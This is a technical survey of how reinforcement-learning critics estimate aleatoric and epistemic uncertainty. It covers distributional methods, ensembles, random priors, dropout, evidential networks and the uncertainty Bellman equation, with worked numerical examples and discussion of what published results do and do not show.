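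Z is also harder to learn while the policy is improving, because a tiny change in the critic can switch the preferred action. In an example from Bellemare and colleagues, state x₁ leads to state x₂, where one action gives a reward of 0 and another gives 1 + ε or −1 + ε with equal probability. If ε = 0.01, the second action is better by 0.01 on average, so its return distribution is the correct one at x₁. If the critic underestimates that action's mean by 0.02, the first action has the higher estimated value, and the target for x₁ becomes a certain 0. The predicted mean at x₁ is then off by only 0.01, but the predicted standard deviation drops from 1 to 0. When two actions are nearly tied, the critic's predicted spread can therefore swing back and forth during training while its mean barely changes.

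The learned spread also includes estimation error. Suppose a state always leads to the same next state, but the critic's estimate for that next state fluctuates during training with a standard deviation of 0.3. With γ = 0.99, the targets also vary by about 0.3, and a Gaussian or quantile head learns that variation as if the environment had produced it. Separating estimation error from the environment's randomness requires an addition such as a second network. Prasad attributed the spurious spread in trained agents to the training process, partly because the same architecture could fit the true distributions when trained on them directly.

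### What theory guarantees

The strongest results are for a fixed policy. Bellemare and colleagues proved that each exact application of the distributional Bellman equation multiplies the Wasserstein distance between any two sets of predictions by at most γ, so repeated application converges to the true Z from any starting point. The Wasserstein distance compares two distributions quantile by quantile. Dabney and colleagues proved a similar result for the version that keeps only N quantiles, which also converges to a single answer, though generally not to Z.

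Rowland and colleagues extended this to learning from samples. If the critic stores its quantiles in a table, the policy stays fixed and the step sizes shrink suitably, the estimates converge with probability 1, even for rewards with infinite variance. When some quantiles are not unique, the estimates may converge to a region instead of a point. For instance, a fair coin flip that pays −1 or 1 has no unique median, since any number between −1 and 1 splits the payoffs evenly.

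For rewards in a bounded range, Rowland and colleagues also limit how far the final answer can be from Z. With m quantiles, the average gap between true and learned quantiles is at most

$$\frac{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}{2m(1-\gamma)}$$

in every state, where V_max and V_min are the largest and smallest conceivable returns. In the two-state task, 100 quantiles give a bound of 1.5 on a range of 30. For a typical deep agent the guarantee is much weaker. With γ = 0.99, 200 quantiles and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is 50 on a range of 200. It falls to about 5 if all randomness ends within ten steps, which is one reason to prefer quantiles to fixed atoms in nearly deterministic tasks.

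In *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that after T rounds of updates with m quantiles, the largest gap between the estimated quantiles and the values they converge to shrinks roughly as √(m/T). Going from 50 to 200 quantiles therefore takes about four times as many rounds for the same precision. The result assumes that every state gets a fresh sample in every round and that rewards have a smooth probability density, so it doesn't cover the corridor or any game that awards fixed numbers of points.

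None of these guarantees covers a neural network that learns a quantile critic while its policy improves. Rowland and colleagues list neural networks and changing policies as future work, and the analysis by Cheng and colleagues also assumes a tabular setting and a fixed policy. Bellemare and colleagues show that when the policy can change, the mean return still converges quickly to its optimal value, but the distribution may not converge.

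Dabney and colleagues checked a learned distribution directly in a small windy gridworld with a fixed policy. They compared 32 learned quantiles at the start state with the returns of 1,000 rollouts, and the distance between the learned and sampled distributions shrank over 10,000 training episodes. This is good evidence that the method works under roughly the conditions the theory covers.

### Why high scores are weak evidence

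Dabney and colleagues report median best scores across 57 Atari games of 79% of the human baseline for DQN, the standard Q-learning agent, and 178% and 211% for the distributional agents C51 and QR-DQN. These scores don't show whether the predicted distributions have the right shape. C51 and QR-DQN choose the action with the highest mean, as DQN does, so an agent with the right means and the wrong shapes would choose the same actions.

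Suppose a version of C51 stores its probabilities in a table, and each update moves them a fraction α of the way toward the projected target. The projection preserves the mean as long as the targets stay within the atoms' range, so the mean also moves a fraction α of the way toward r + γQ(s′, a′), as in ordinary temporal-difference learning. The agent would make the same choices if it had learned only the mean, so any gain from C51 must come from how neural networks train. *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists better optimization as one possible explanation, since a distribution may be a more stable learning target, and notes that most of the evidence for an advantage comes from deep networks.

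Quantile methods can help even in tabular settings, though again by improving the estimate of the mean. *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation* (2023) studies them purely as a way to estimate Q, and Rowland and colleagues note that they can outperform ordinary temporal-difference learning in random environments. This is probably because a single extreme reward cannot move a quantile estimate very far.

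On Atari, QR-DQN reached a higher median score with the biased Huber loss (211%) than with the unbiased quantile loss (199%). The gap is small, but if the gains came from correct quantiles, one would expect the unbiased loss to score higher. Prasad likewise found no relation between an agent's score and the accuracy of its strongest predictions about risk.

### Using one-step randomness to limit overestimation

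Özalp (2026), in *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, uses learned randomness to correct the mean itself. In actor-critic methods a separate network, the actor, chooses the actions, and training pushes it toward actions that the critic values highly. The actor therefore exploits the critic's upward errors, as maximization does in Q-learning. The usual remedy is to train two or more critics and use the lowest estimate. Stochastic Actor-Critic (STAC) trains one critic with a Gaussian head and subtracts a multiple β of its standard deviation:

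$$y = r + \gamma\left(\mu' - \beta\sigma' - \alpha \log \pi(a' \mid s')\right)$$

Here μ′ and σ′ are the critic's predictions for the next state and action, and the last term is Soft Actor-Critic's bonus for random behavior. The actor also maximizes μ − βσ plus this bonus.

Because y contains no random draw from the next state's distribution, σ describes the randomness of only one step. In a task of 100 fair coin flips for ±1 without discounting, σ at the start would be 1, but the full return would have a standard deviation of 10. An evaluator who compared σ with complete returns would wrongly call the critic overconfident.

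Özalp argues that one-step randomness is the right quantity because overestimation arises at each update. In the paper's analysis, the overestimation that one update adds is at most

$$\frac{\gamma}{2\tilde\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'}\sigma^2(s',a')\right],$$

where α̃ is smaller the more fully the actor exploits the critic. The bound requires the critic's distribution to have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. It therefore relies on σ being large enough, which is a claim about calibration.

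On nine simulated control tasks with five training runs each, STAC had the highest final score on four. On eight of the nine, it also beat a variant that used the minimum of two critics, which supports the idea that pessimism does not need an ensemble. But Özalp chose the best-scoring β and dropout settings (random disabling of network units during training) separately for each task. On three tasks, including one of STAC's four wins, the best β was 0, so the critic's σ did not affect the targets and influenced learning only by weighting errors in the loss.

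Özalp did check the critic's mean, by subtracting the discounted return of evaluation episodes from the critic's prediction. Raising β pushed this error downward, as intended, but too much pessimism led to underestimation and lower scores. Part of the measured error may arise because the evaluation episodes used the policy without its random component, while the critic's target includes a bonus for randomness. In a separate navigation task, agents with a higher β took a longer path around a danger zone. This shows that σ carries some information about risk, though Özalp did only one training run per value of β.

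The paper does not test whether σ has the right size. A critic whose σ was twice the correct size would give the same targets with half the β, and tuning β by score would hide the error. The name "aleatoric" is also questionable in the six tasks that use the MuJoCo physics simulator, which Özalp describes as not inherently random. The variation that σ learns there comes from the actor's random choices and from the changing networks. An evaluator could separate these by freezing the networks, restarting the simulator many times from the same state and action, and comparing σ with the standard deviation of the resulting targets. Any amount by which σ exceeded that standard deviation would come from training.

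## Estimating what the agent does not yet know

Most estimates of epistemic uncertainty are built from differences between critics, the same kind of differences that contaminate STAC's σ. The usual approach trains several critics, or one network that can give several answers, and treats the spread of the predictions as uncertainty about Q. Bayesian inference would in principle give the right spread, but nobody can compute it exactly for all the weights of a deep network, so practical methods approximate it in different ways.

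### Ensembles and bootstrapped DQN

An ensemble consists of K critics with the same architecture and different random initial weights. To evaluate an action, the agent runs all K critics and computes the mean and variance of their predictions:

$$\bar Q = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^K Q_k, \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{epistemic}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^K (Q_k - \bar Q)^2.$$

Training an ensemble of K critics and predicting with it both take about K times as much compute as with one critic. The spread of the critics' predictions is also a noisy estimate. With ten critics whose predictions follow a normal distribution, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about a quarter.

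If all members of an ensemble learn from the same data, they can differ only through their initial weights and the randomness of training. Critics that store their values in a table would all learn the same values. For example, after 25 coin flips with an average payoff of 0.04, every member would predict 0.04. The statistical bootstrap solves this by giving each member its own random sample of the data.

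In *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016) adapted this idea to Q-learning with little extra computation. Their network has one shared body and ten output layers, called heads. A random mask decides which heads train on which data, and each head has its own target network. At the start of each episode, the agent picks a head at random and follows it until the episode ends. This is an approximate form of Thompson sampling, which chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one.

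The masking probability affects the size of the uncertainty. Suppose each head sees each of n coin flips with probability p. For large n, the variance across heads is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

With p = 0.5 and 25 flips, the spread is about 0.2, which matches the standard error. With p = 0.9 it is 0.07, a third of the standard error, and with p = 1 it is 0.

On Atari games, however, bootstrapped DQN scored about equally well for every p. Osband and colleagues therefore chose p = 1, which trains every head on the same data and made the agent less than 20% slower than DQN. They suggest that the heads still differed because each had its own targets and because deep networks with different initial weights generalize differently. Atari games are also deterministic, so transitions have no random outcomes for resampling to capture. These results support sharing data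 between heads on Atari, but they are not evidence that the spread between the heads is the right size.

### Why critics agree about states they have never seen

Ensemble members can disagree little where data are absent, because networks with the same architecture tend to generalize alike. Suppose each member fits the values of two visited states with independent errors of standard deviation 0.05 and interpolates linearly between them. Halfway across the gap, the standard deviation of their predictions is only 0.05/√2 ≈ 0.035, less than at the visited states. If the true value function has a peak in the gap, all the members miss it. Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested an ensemble of ten that failed in such gaps.

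Sparse rewards make the problem worse. An agent that has seen only zero rewards can fit all its data by predicting 0 everywhere, and every ensemble member may learn to do this. Resampling the data does not help, because every resample also contains only zeros.

The DeepSea benchmark tests exploration by requiring an agent to make N correct moves in a row to earn a reward of 1, with a small penalty for each correct move. For N = 20, random exploration needs about a million episodes. Vashishtha (2026), in *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution*, trained an agent on randomly reweighted versions of its real transitions, and the agent never found the reward in ten runs of 10,000 episodes each. With invented transitions added to the training data, the agent solved the task in every run, after about 600 episodes on average. These transitions had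 random rewards between 0 and 1, which made unvisited states look promising.

### Fixed random priors

A simpler way to keep ensemble members apart is to give each one a random function that never changes. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define each member's prediction as

$$Q_k(s,a) = f_k(s,a) + p_k(s,a),$$

where f_k is a trainable network and p_k is a randomly initialized network with frozen weights. Training fits the sum to the data. Near the data, f_k learns to cancel p_k and the members agree. Far from the data, nothing forces this cancellation, so the members can keep their different predictions.

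For linear models with normally distributed noise, this procedure gives exactly the Bayesian answer. The coin shows how, if we treat its payoffs as normal with variance 1 and give its mean a prior with mean 0 and variance 1:

1. Member k draws a prior value p_k from the prior.
2. It adds fresh random noise of variance 1 to each of the n observed payoffs.
3. It chooses f_k to minimize the squared errors of p_k + f_k on the noisy payoffs, plus a penalty of f_k².

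The member's prediction is the sum of p_k and the noisy payoffs, divided by n + 1. The standard deviation of this prediction across members is 1/√(n + 1), which is 1 before any flips and 0.196 after 25. Without the noise in step 2, it would be 1/(n + 1), or 0.038 after 25 flips, about five times too small. The uncertainty therefore comes from the prior when there are no data, and mostly from the noise (or resampling) once there are some.

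In deep networks, the evidence about these uncertainty estimates comes mainly from exploration. Osband and colleagues compared three ensembles of 20 networks on DeepSea at sizes up to N = 60. Pulling each member's weights toward its random initial values gave little benefit. Only the ensemble with added prior functions scaled well, with learning time growing roughly as N³. It was also the only agent to earn positive reward on a task that requires swinging a pole upright.

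These results show that the uncertainty lasted long enough to be useful, but they don't show that it was the right size. The size depends on a scale factor that multiplies p_k. In a state far from all data, doubling this factor roughly doubles the spread, and no observation can show which value is right. Researchers usually tune the factor for reward.

### Epistemic neural networks

An epistemic neural network can produce many predictions without storing many networks. It takes an extra, randomly drawn input z, called the epistemic index. Each z gives a different prediction for the same state, and the spread of these predictions is the uncertainty estimate. An ensemble is a special case in which z selects a member.

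*Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) introduced the epinet, a small network that takes a random input z and whose output is added to that of a large conventional network. On ImageNet image classification, a network with an epinet made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks, with fewer parameters than two networks from the ensemble. Joint predictions give the probability of several outcomes together, which can reveal epistemic uncertainty that single predictions hide. For example, a fair coin and a coin that is equally likely to have two heads or two tails both have a 50% chance of heads on a single flip, but the probability of two heads in a row is 1/4 for the first and 1/2 for the second.

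*Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) also found much better joint predictions, with not much more computation than the base network needs. Neither result involves bootstrapped targets, so both are weak evidence about critics.

An epistemic network usually contains a fixed random prior too, and the prior's form affects the uncertainty estimate. Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that the usual choice, a random network with ReLU activations, was nearly linear across their regression task. A few data points were therefore enough to determine it nearly everywhere, and the uncertainty collapsed between clusters of data, as it did for the plain ensemble. They replaced this prior with a sum of random cosine waves that approximates a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. The process's length scale ℓ sets how quickly the functions can change.

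The effect of ℓ is easy to compute for a Gaussian process with one noise-free observation. At distance d from the observation, the remaining fraction of the prior standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{1 - e^{-d^2/\ell^2}}.$$

In a Gaussian process critic with a squared-exponential kernel and one noise-free observation, the posterior standard deviation is 47% of the prior standard deviation at half a length scale from the observation and 99% at two length scales. A length scale that is far too long makes the critic overconfident in gaps between data, and one that is far too short keeps it from generalizing to nearby states. The approach also needs a meaningful distance between states, which is easier to define for joint angles than for raw pixels.

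### Monte Carlo dropout

Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units at prediction time as well as during training. The agent runs the network K times with different random masks and uses the variance of the outputs as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Only one network needs training, but each estimate takes K forward passes.

The weakness of dropout is that its rate does not depend on the amount of data. Osband and colleagues prove that if training minimizes the average loss over the data, duplicating the whole dataset leaves the distribution of dropout predictions unchanged. An agent that has seen each outcome once is therefore as uncertain as one that has seen each outcome a thousand times.

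The spread of a network's random outputs can stay the same however much data it is trained on. Suppose a network has a single weight w, outputs w with probability 1/2 and 0 otherwise, and is trained to minimize the average squared error on a coin's payoffs. The error when the output is 0 does not depend on w, so the best w is the average payoff. If that average is 0.04, the outputs are 0.04 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The standard deviation is 0.02 after 25 flips, when the true standard error is 0.2, and still 0.02 after 2,500 flips with the same average, when the true standard error is also 0.02. If the average payoff were 10, the standard deviation would be 5. Larger networks behave less crudely, but their spread need not shrink with more data either.

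The spread can still change as the data change, and researchers can lower the dropout rate during training. Clements and colleagues tried several schedules for lowering it in a task about choosing edible mushrooms and kept the best one, so the uncertainty estimate depends on the schedule.

The bootstrapped DQN paper made an early comparison of bootstrapped networks and dropout, using 20 noisy points from a curve with a gap in the middle. The bootstrapped networks gave plausible uncertainty ranges. Dropout's samples were spiky, its mean in the gap went far outside the range of the data, and its uncertainty fell to almost zero in some places with data. This was a visual comparison on one small problem, in a paper proposing one of the two methods, so it is best read as a reason why the field turned toward ensembles.

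In a more recent test, Vashishtha fitted noisy observations on a ring and measured how much ten sampled models disagreed on the ring and in the empty hole at its center. The disagreement is measured in nats, a unit of information.

| Method | In the hole | On the ring | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 0.29 | 0.06 | 6.9 s |
| Ensemble with random priors | 0.54 | 0.14 | 5.4 s |
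| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.7 s |
| Variational network (a learned distribution for each weight) | 0.07 | 0.09 | 2.1 s |
| Vashishtha's method (invented data points) | 1.41 | 0.18 | 5.9 s |

Dropout's predictions varied more in the hole than the plain ensemble's did, but they separated the hole from the ring less clearly. The variational network's uncertainty was slightly lower where it had no data than where it had data.

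An uncertainty estimate can differ sharply between hole and ring and still be miscalibrated. If the predictions are roughly normal, the plain ensemble's 0.29 nats corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.27, given the noise of 0.3 in the data. The true function varies between −1 and 1 inside the hole, and even the best constant guess there has a typical error of 0.46, so the ensemble was probably overconfident. Vashishtha's 1.41 nats corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.2, but that is largely due to the invented data, whose target values had a standard deviation of 1.5.

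### Separating the two uncertainties with quantile critics

An ensemble of quantile critics estimates both kinds of uncertainty. Let y_i(θ) be the i-th of N quantiles predicted by a network with weights θ. Let ȳ_i be its average over networks and m the average of everything. Clements and colleagues split each prediction's distance from m into two parts:

$$y_i(\theta) - m = \left[y_i(\theta) - \bar y_i\right] + \left[\bar y_i - m\right].$$

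Squaring both sides and averaging over networks and quantiles leaves only the two squared terms, because the cross term vanishes as it did in the law of total variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\theta,i}(y_i) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_i\left[\mathrm{Var}_\theta(y_i)\right]}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_i\left(\mathbb{E}_\theta[y_i]\right)}_{\text{aleatoric}}.$$

Epistemic variance is the variance across networks, averaged over quantiles. Aleatoric variance is the variance over quantiles of the average network.

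The quantile formula gives the same total variance as the law of total variance over hypotheses h, but splits it differently. The earlier formula counts only disagreement about the mean return as epistemic, while the quantile formula also counts disagreement about the shape of the return distribution. Suppose the two hypotheses from the earlier example, a payoff of ±1 and a certain 0, are two equally plausible networks with quantiles (−1, 1) and (0, 0). The earlier formula gives an epistemic variance of 0 and an aleatoric variance of 0.5. The quantile formula gives 0.25 for each, so its epistemic term reflects the networks' disagreement.

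Estimating these averages well would take many networks. Clements and colleagues show that two networks, A and B, are enough for an unbiased estimate:

$$\tilde\sigma^2_{\text{epistemic}} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_i\left[(y_i(A)-y_i(B))^2\right], \qquad \tilde\sigma^2_{\text{aleatoric}} = \mathrm{Cov}_i\left(y_i(A),\, y_i(B)\right).$$

The difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of one draw, which explains the factor of one half. The covariance works because the networks' errors are independent of each other and average out, leaving only the variation that both networks share. For two networks with four quantiles each:

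| Quantile | Network A | Network B | Squared difference | Product of deviations from each network's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | (−3)(−2.5) = 7.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | (−1)(−2.5) = 2.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 4 | (1)(1.5) = 1.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 8 | 4 | (3)(3.5) = 10.5 |
| Average | 3 | 4.5 | 3 | 5.5 |

The epistemic variance is 3/2 = 1.5 (standard deviation 1.22) and the aleatoric variance is 5.5 (standard deviation 2.35), for a total variance of 7.

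An interval for Q should be based on 1.125, which is half the squared difference between the two networks' estimates of Q, 3 and 4.5. The other 0.375 of the 1.5 is disagreement about the shape of the return distribution, so using the full 1.5 would make the interval too wide.

The estimators are unbiased as long as the two networks are independent draws from the posterior. The estimate from a single pair is reliable only if the errors of a network's different outputs are also uncorrelated. Suppose these errors are normal with equal variances. With 50 uncorrelated quantiles, the estimated epistemic variance is typically within about 20% of the true one. If all the quantiles instead move up and down together, 50 are no more informative than one, and the estimate is less than a tenth of the true variance in about a quarter of pairs.

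Clements and colleagues found strong correlations in networks with 10 units per layer, and these networks gave poor uncertainty estimates. With 100 units per layer, one network with 20 outputs gave nearly the same uncertainty as 20 separate networks. They also found that estimates from all 190 pairs in a set of 20 networks agreed on average with the estimate from the full set, and varied less as the number of quantiles grew.

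Those tests used fixed data, but in a critic, an error in the next state's value shifts every quantile of the target, and wider networks do not prevent this. The method also trains both networks on targets averaged over the two, so an error in the shared target never appears as disagreement between them. The method does add little compute. On Atari, two heads on a shared body increased training time by about 10%.

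### Evidential networks

Evidential networks estimate epistemic uncertainty in a single pass. Instead of predicting one normal distribution, the network predicts a distribution over normal distributions. In the version from *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019), it has four outputs, written μ₀, κ, α and β in *Multivariate Deep Evidential Regression* (2021). The prediction is μ₀, and the two variances are

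$$\sigma^2_{\text{aleatoric}} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha-1}, \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{epistemic}} = \frac{\beta}{(\alpha-1)\,\kappa}.$$

Here κ acts like a number of observations. With α = 13.5, β = 12.5 and κ = 25, the aleatoric variance is 1 and the epistemic variance is 1/25 = 0.04, which is correct for 25 coin flips.

Training does not tie κ to the real amount of data. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of each target, averaged over all the normal distributions the network considers possible. That average is a Student's t distribution, in which β and κ appear only through the combination β(1 + κ)/κ. This equals 13 both for the numbers above and for β = 6.5 and κ = 1, so the fit is equally good, but the second pair makes both variances 0.52. The data determine the total of 1.04 but not how it is split between the two variances, so the loss needs an extra penalty to determine the split.

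Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, conclude that the method is a heuristic and not an exact way to quantify uncertainty. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* extends the criticism to classification and count data. It argues that a faithful estimate should match how much the fitted model varies across training sets, and that estimates from evidential methods do not.

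Some evidential losses have a different flaw, which *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) summarizes. Their minimum puts all the probability on a single point, so perfect training would remove the epistemic uncertainty altogether. Adding a penalty that favors spread prevents this collapse, but the strength of the penalty then affects how much uncertainty remains. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* that the learned uncertainty may not vanish even with infinite data.

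Defenders reply that the estimates are still useful. The click-model paper acknowledges the criticism but uses an evidential method anyway, arguing that early stopping and a penalty for overconfidence make it a reasonable proxy. Charpentier and colleagues rated evidential networks above dropout and ensembles because they expected uncertainty to fall with more data and rise in unfamiliar environments. Even Shen and colleagues accept that the methods can work well in applications, and find that adding uncertainty about the model itself improves them but requires more computation.

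This reply is convincing for tasks that only need to rank uncertainties, such as detecting unfamiliar states. But it doesn't support an evidential critic's 90% interval, because that interval depends on the absolute size of the uncertainty.

### Methods in use in 2025 and 2026

Ensembles were already the most common choice in 2022. Of the 14 works that Lockwood and Si list in their review, ten use several critics or heads and three use dropout, with one using both. Recent work still relies on disagreement within an ensemble, often to make targets more cautious. In *Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures*, Soffair and Katz (2026) subtract α times the standard deviation across critics from the lowest prediction in the ensemble. With α = 0.2, this raised average scores on six simulated control tasks by 18.5% for TD3 and 18.8% for SAC, two standard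 actor-critic algorithms.

With two critics, the lower prediction is one standard deviation below their mean, so α = 0.2 only increases the penalty from 1 to 1.2 standard deviations. The method also trains all critics on the same target, which tends to make them more alike. As with STAC, tuning α for reward would hide an error in the size of the standard deviation.

Newer exploration methods try to avoid the computation an ensemble needs or the collapse of uncertainty between data clusters. Diaz-Bone and colleagues use an epistemic network with the cosine prior. Vashishtha's agent keeps a single Q-network and retrains it briefly before each episode on a new random mixture of real and invented transitions. It took 0.43 milliseconds per step on DeepSea, compared with 1.05 for an ensemble of 20 with random priors and 0.38 for plain DQN. But one network gives only one sample of Q, so an evaluator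 who wants an interval has to train several.

Researchers use evidential critics when they need an uncertainty estimate from a single forward pass. *Uncertainty-Driven Replay Memory for Reinforcement Learning* uses them to manage stored experience, and *Overcoming Non-stationary Dynamics with Evidential Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) builds them into a policy-gradient method. *SEVI* (2026) uses one as a safety critic for learning in the real world, where a recovery policy takes over when the predicted risk or the epistemic uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The data do not determine the scale of evidential uncertainty, so a threshold that works for one trained critic may be too strict or too lax for another.

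## Carrying uncertainty from later states back to earlier ones

In ordinary regression, a model's uncertainty about an input depends mostly on how much data it has near that input. A critic must also account for uncertainty about the next state's value, because its training target includes its own prediction of that value. An agent can visit a state thousands of times and still be very unsure of its value if the state leads to others it has rarely visited.

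In one example, state A leads to B, B leads to C, and the episode ends after C. In C the agent can stop or flip a coin, and the policy under evaluation always flips. The flip and the steps out of A and B each give a random reward with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean. The agent has passed through A and B 10,000 times but has flipped the coin only 25 times.

The mean reward then has a standard error of 0.01 in A and B and 0.2 for the flip. With γ = 0.9, the variance of the estimated value at B is 0.0001 + 0.81 × 0.04 = 0.0325, a standard deviation of 0.18. At A, the variance is 0.0001 + 0.81 × 0.0325 = 0.0264, a standard deviation of 0.16. Using only the data at A would give a standard deviation of 0.01, and a 90% interval based on it would contain the true value about 8% of the time.

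### The uncertainty Bellman equation

The calculation for the chain is a special case of the uncertainty Bellman equation:

$$u(s,a) = \nu(s,a) + \gamma^2 \sum_{s',a'} \pi(a'\mid s')\,\bar p(s'\mid s,a)\,u(s',a')$$

The local uncertainty ν is the uncertainty about the immediate reward and the next state, and p̄ is the agent's average estimate of the transition probabilities. The discount factor γ is squared because multiplying a quantity by γ multiplies its variance by γ².

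*The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* proves that u is at least as large as the variance of Q^π under the agent's posterior. The proof assumes that no state repeats within an episode and that mean rewards lie in a known range. If the posterior is badly wrong, u can still be far smaller than the real squared error.

Many exploration methods instead give the agent a bonus at each step, proportional to the standard deviation at that step, and these bonuses add up. Suppose one action gives a single reward, and another leads through ten steps whose rewards each have a tenth of that reward's variance. After the same number of tries, the values of the two actions are equally uncertain, but the second action's ten standard deviations add up to √10 ≈ 3.2 times the correct figure. The agent must therefore try the second action ten times as often before the two actions' total bonuses match.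 In a simulation of this case, an agent using the uncertainty Bellman equation found the better action much sooner than one using the bonuses.

Adding variances is correct here because the errors at the ten steps are independent. A neural network that generalizes can make the same error at all ten steps, and then the standard deviations add instead.

The bound can be very loose when transitions are random. Its local term is the variance of the mean reward plus Q²_max times a measure of uncertainty about the next state, where Q_max is the largest possible value. Suppose an episode has ten steps with mean rewards between −1 and 1, so Q_max is 10, and an action taken 100 times has led to each of two next states 50 times. The local term is about 0.01 + 10² × 0.01 = 1.01. If the agent knows the values of the two next states and they differ by 1, the real variance is about 0.01 + 0.25/100 = 0.0125.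 The standard deviation implied by the bound is therefore about nine times too large.

For Atari games, the paper adds a second output to DQN and trains that output on the recursion. The median score rose from 79% of the human level to 95%, or to 126% when the uncertainty updates spanned 150 steps. The agent multiplied the estimated standard deviation by 0.01, a factor chosen by a parameter sweep, so the scores are not evidence that the estimates were the right size.

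### An exact recursion

*Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) derives a recursion whose solution equals the posterior variance of the value instead of bounding it. The paper's toy problem can be written as a two-stage gamble. The agent passes the first stage with probability δ, which is either 0.7 or 0.6, and then wins 100 with probability β, which is either 0.5 or 0.4. All four combinations are equally plausible. The value at the second stage is 50 or 40, with a variance of 25. The value at the start is 100δβ, which is 35, 30, 28 or 24, with a variance of 15.7.

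The tightest earlier bound gives a variance of 21.3 at the start, which is 36% too high. It adds 0.05² × 45² = 5.06 for the uncertainty in δ and 0.65 × 25 = 16.25 for the uncertainty carried back from the second stage. The second term is too large because the starting value is the second-stage value multiplied by δ, so the variance of 25 should be multiplied by the average of δ², which is 0.425, not the average of δ.

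Luis and colleagues fix this by changing the local term to

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\pi,\bar p}\left[\bar V(s')\right] - \mathbb{E}_p\left[\mathrm{Var}_{\pi,p}\left[V^p(s')\right]\right].$$

The first part is the variance of the next state's average value when the next state follows the averaged model p̄. The second is the variance of the next state's value within each plausible model p, averaged over the models. In the gamble these are 460.7 and 461.3, so the local term is −0.6. Adding it to the carried-back 16.25 removes the excess and gives the correct 15.7.

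The excess disappears when the environment and the policy are deterministic, as in the chain from A to C. In the gamble, it makes a 90% interval 17% too wide. If the posterior were normal, that interval would contain the true value about 94% of the time. This error is much smaller than the one caused by ignoring the later states.

The exact result holds only if no state repeats within an episode and the agent's errors about transitions from different states are independent. Neural networks violate the independence assumption, so the deep version sets negative local terms to zero, which makes the result an upper bound again. This version also needs an ensemble of learned models of the environment, each with its own critic. Luis and colleagues found faster learning on hard exploration tasks, but they did not compare the estimated variances with actual value errors in those tasks.

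### Ensembles with separate or shared targets

An ensemble can carry uncertainty back to earlier states without a separate equation if each critic bootstraps from its own predictions. Bootstrapped DQN does this. Each head has its own target network, and *UCB Exploration via Q-Ensembles* (2017) explains that each head also selects its own next action.

If each member of an ensemble trains on its own resample of the chain data, the members' estimates for the coin flip differ by about 0.2. When each member uses its own estimate for the coin flip as the target for B, and its own estimate for B as the target for A, the estimates for B and A also differ by the right amount. If all members instead use the ensemble's average prediction, they share the same target, and only the resampled rewards at B and A still differ.

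| Standard deviation across members | Coin flip in C | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate targets | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Shared average target | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If the critics share a target, their spread at A is 16 times too small, the same error as estimating uncertainty from the data at A alone. Separate targets carry back only the disagreement the critics have at later states, so tabular critics trained on identical data would have nothing to carry back.

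Many actor-critic methods train all ensemble members on one pessimistic target, such as the ensemble mean minus one standard deviation. In the chain, this lowers the mean at A by 0.17 and leaves a spread of 0.01. The lower bound is then 0.18 below the unpenalized value, close to the 0.16 that separate targets give. The lower bound looks reasonable, but the spread is useless as an error bar because the uncertainty now appears as a lower mean.

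Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) prove in *Why So Pessimistic?* that a lower bound from an ensemble trained on a shared target can be optimistic. Their proof covers infinitely wide networks that differ only in their initial weights. Fitting the value of one state-action pair changes the prediction at another, and the coefficient of this effect can be negative. Suppose the members' local standard deviation is 0.1 at one pair and 0.5 at a second pair, which affects the first with a coefficient of −0.5. With a shared target and γ = 0.9, the penalty after one more update is 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.125, which raises the value instead of lowering it. With separate targets, the errors combine before the method takes their standard deviation, so the penalty can't be negative. If the errors are independent, it is √(0.1² + 0.225²) ≈ 0.25.

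Ghasemipour and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with linear critics and found that the shared target gave a bonus to at least one state-action pair in 221 of them.

They also tested 64 small networks on a continuous chain where the policy always moves right toward a reward, and they deleted all data from the middle third. Uncertainty should be low to the right of this gap, rise from right to left across it, and stay high to the left, because every run from the left must cross the gap. Separate targets produced this pattern. They judged the result by its shape and did not test whether the intervals had correct coverage. They also found that the variances became very small as they widened the networks, unless they switched to a parameterization that lets wide networks keep learning features.

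Separate targets beat the earlier state of the art on difficult maze tasks in offline benchmarks, where agents learn from a fixed dataset. Shared pessimistic targets failed completely on those tasks, though the two implementations differ by two lines of code. On easier locomotion tasks, sharing the minimum over four critics worked as well as using separate targets.

These agents used a lower bound four or eight standard deviations below the mean, with the multiple tuned for each task. Such large multiples suggest that the spread understates the errors that matter to the agent, but because they were tuned for reward, they don't measure by how much. Training 64 separate networks also ran at about a ninth of the speed of training one, and ensembles that shared layers to reduce computation were unreliable in the mazes.

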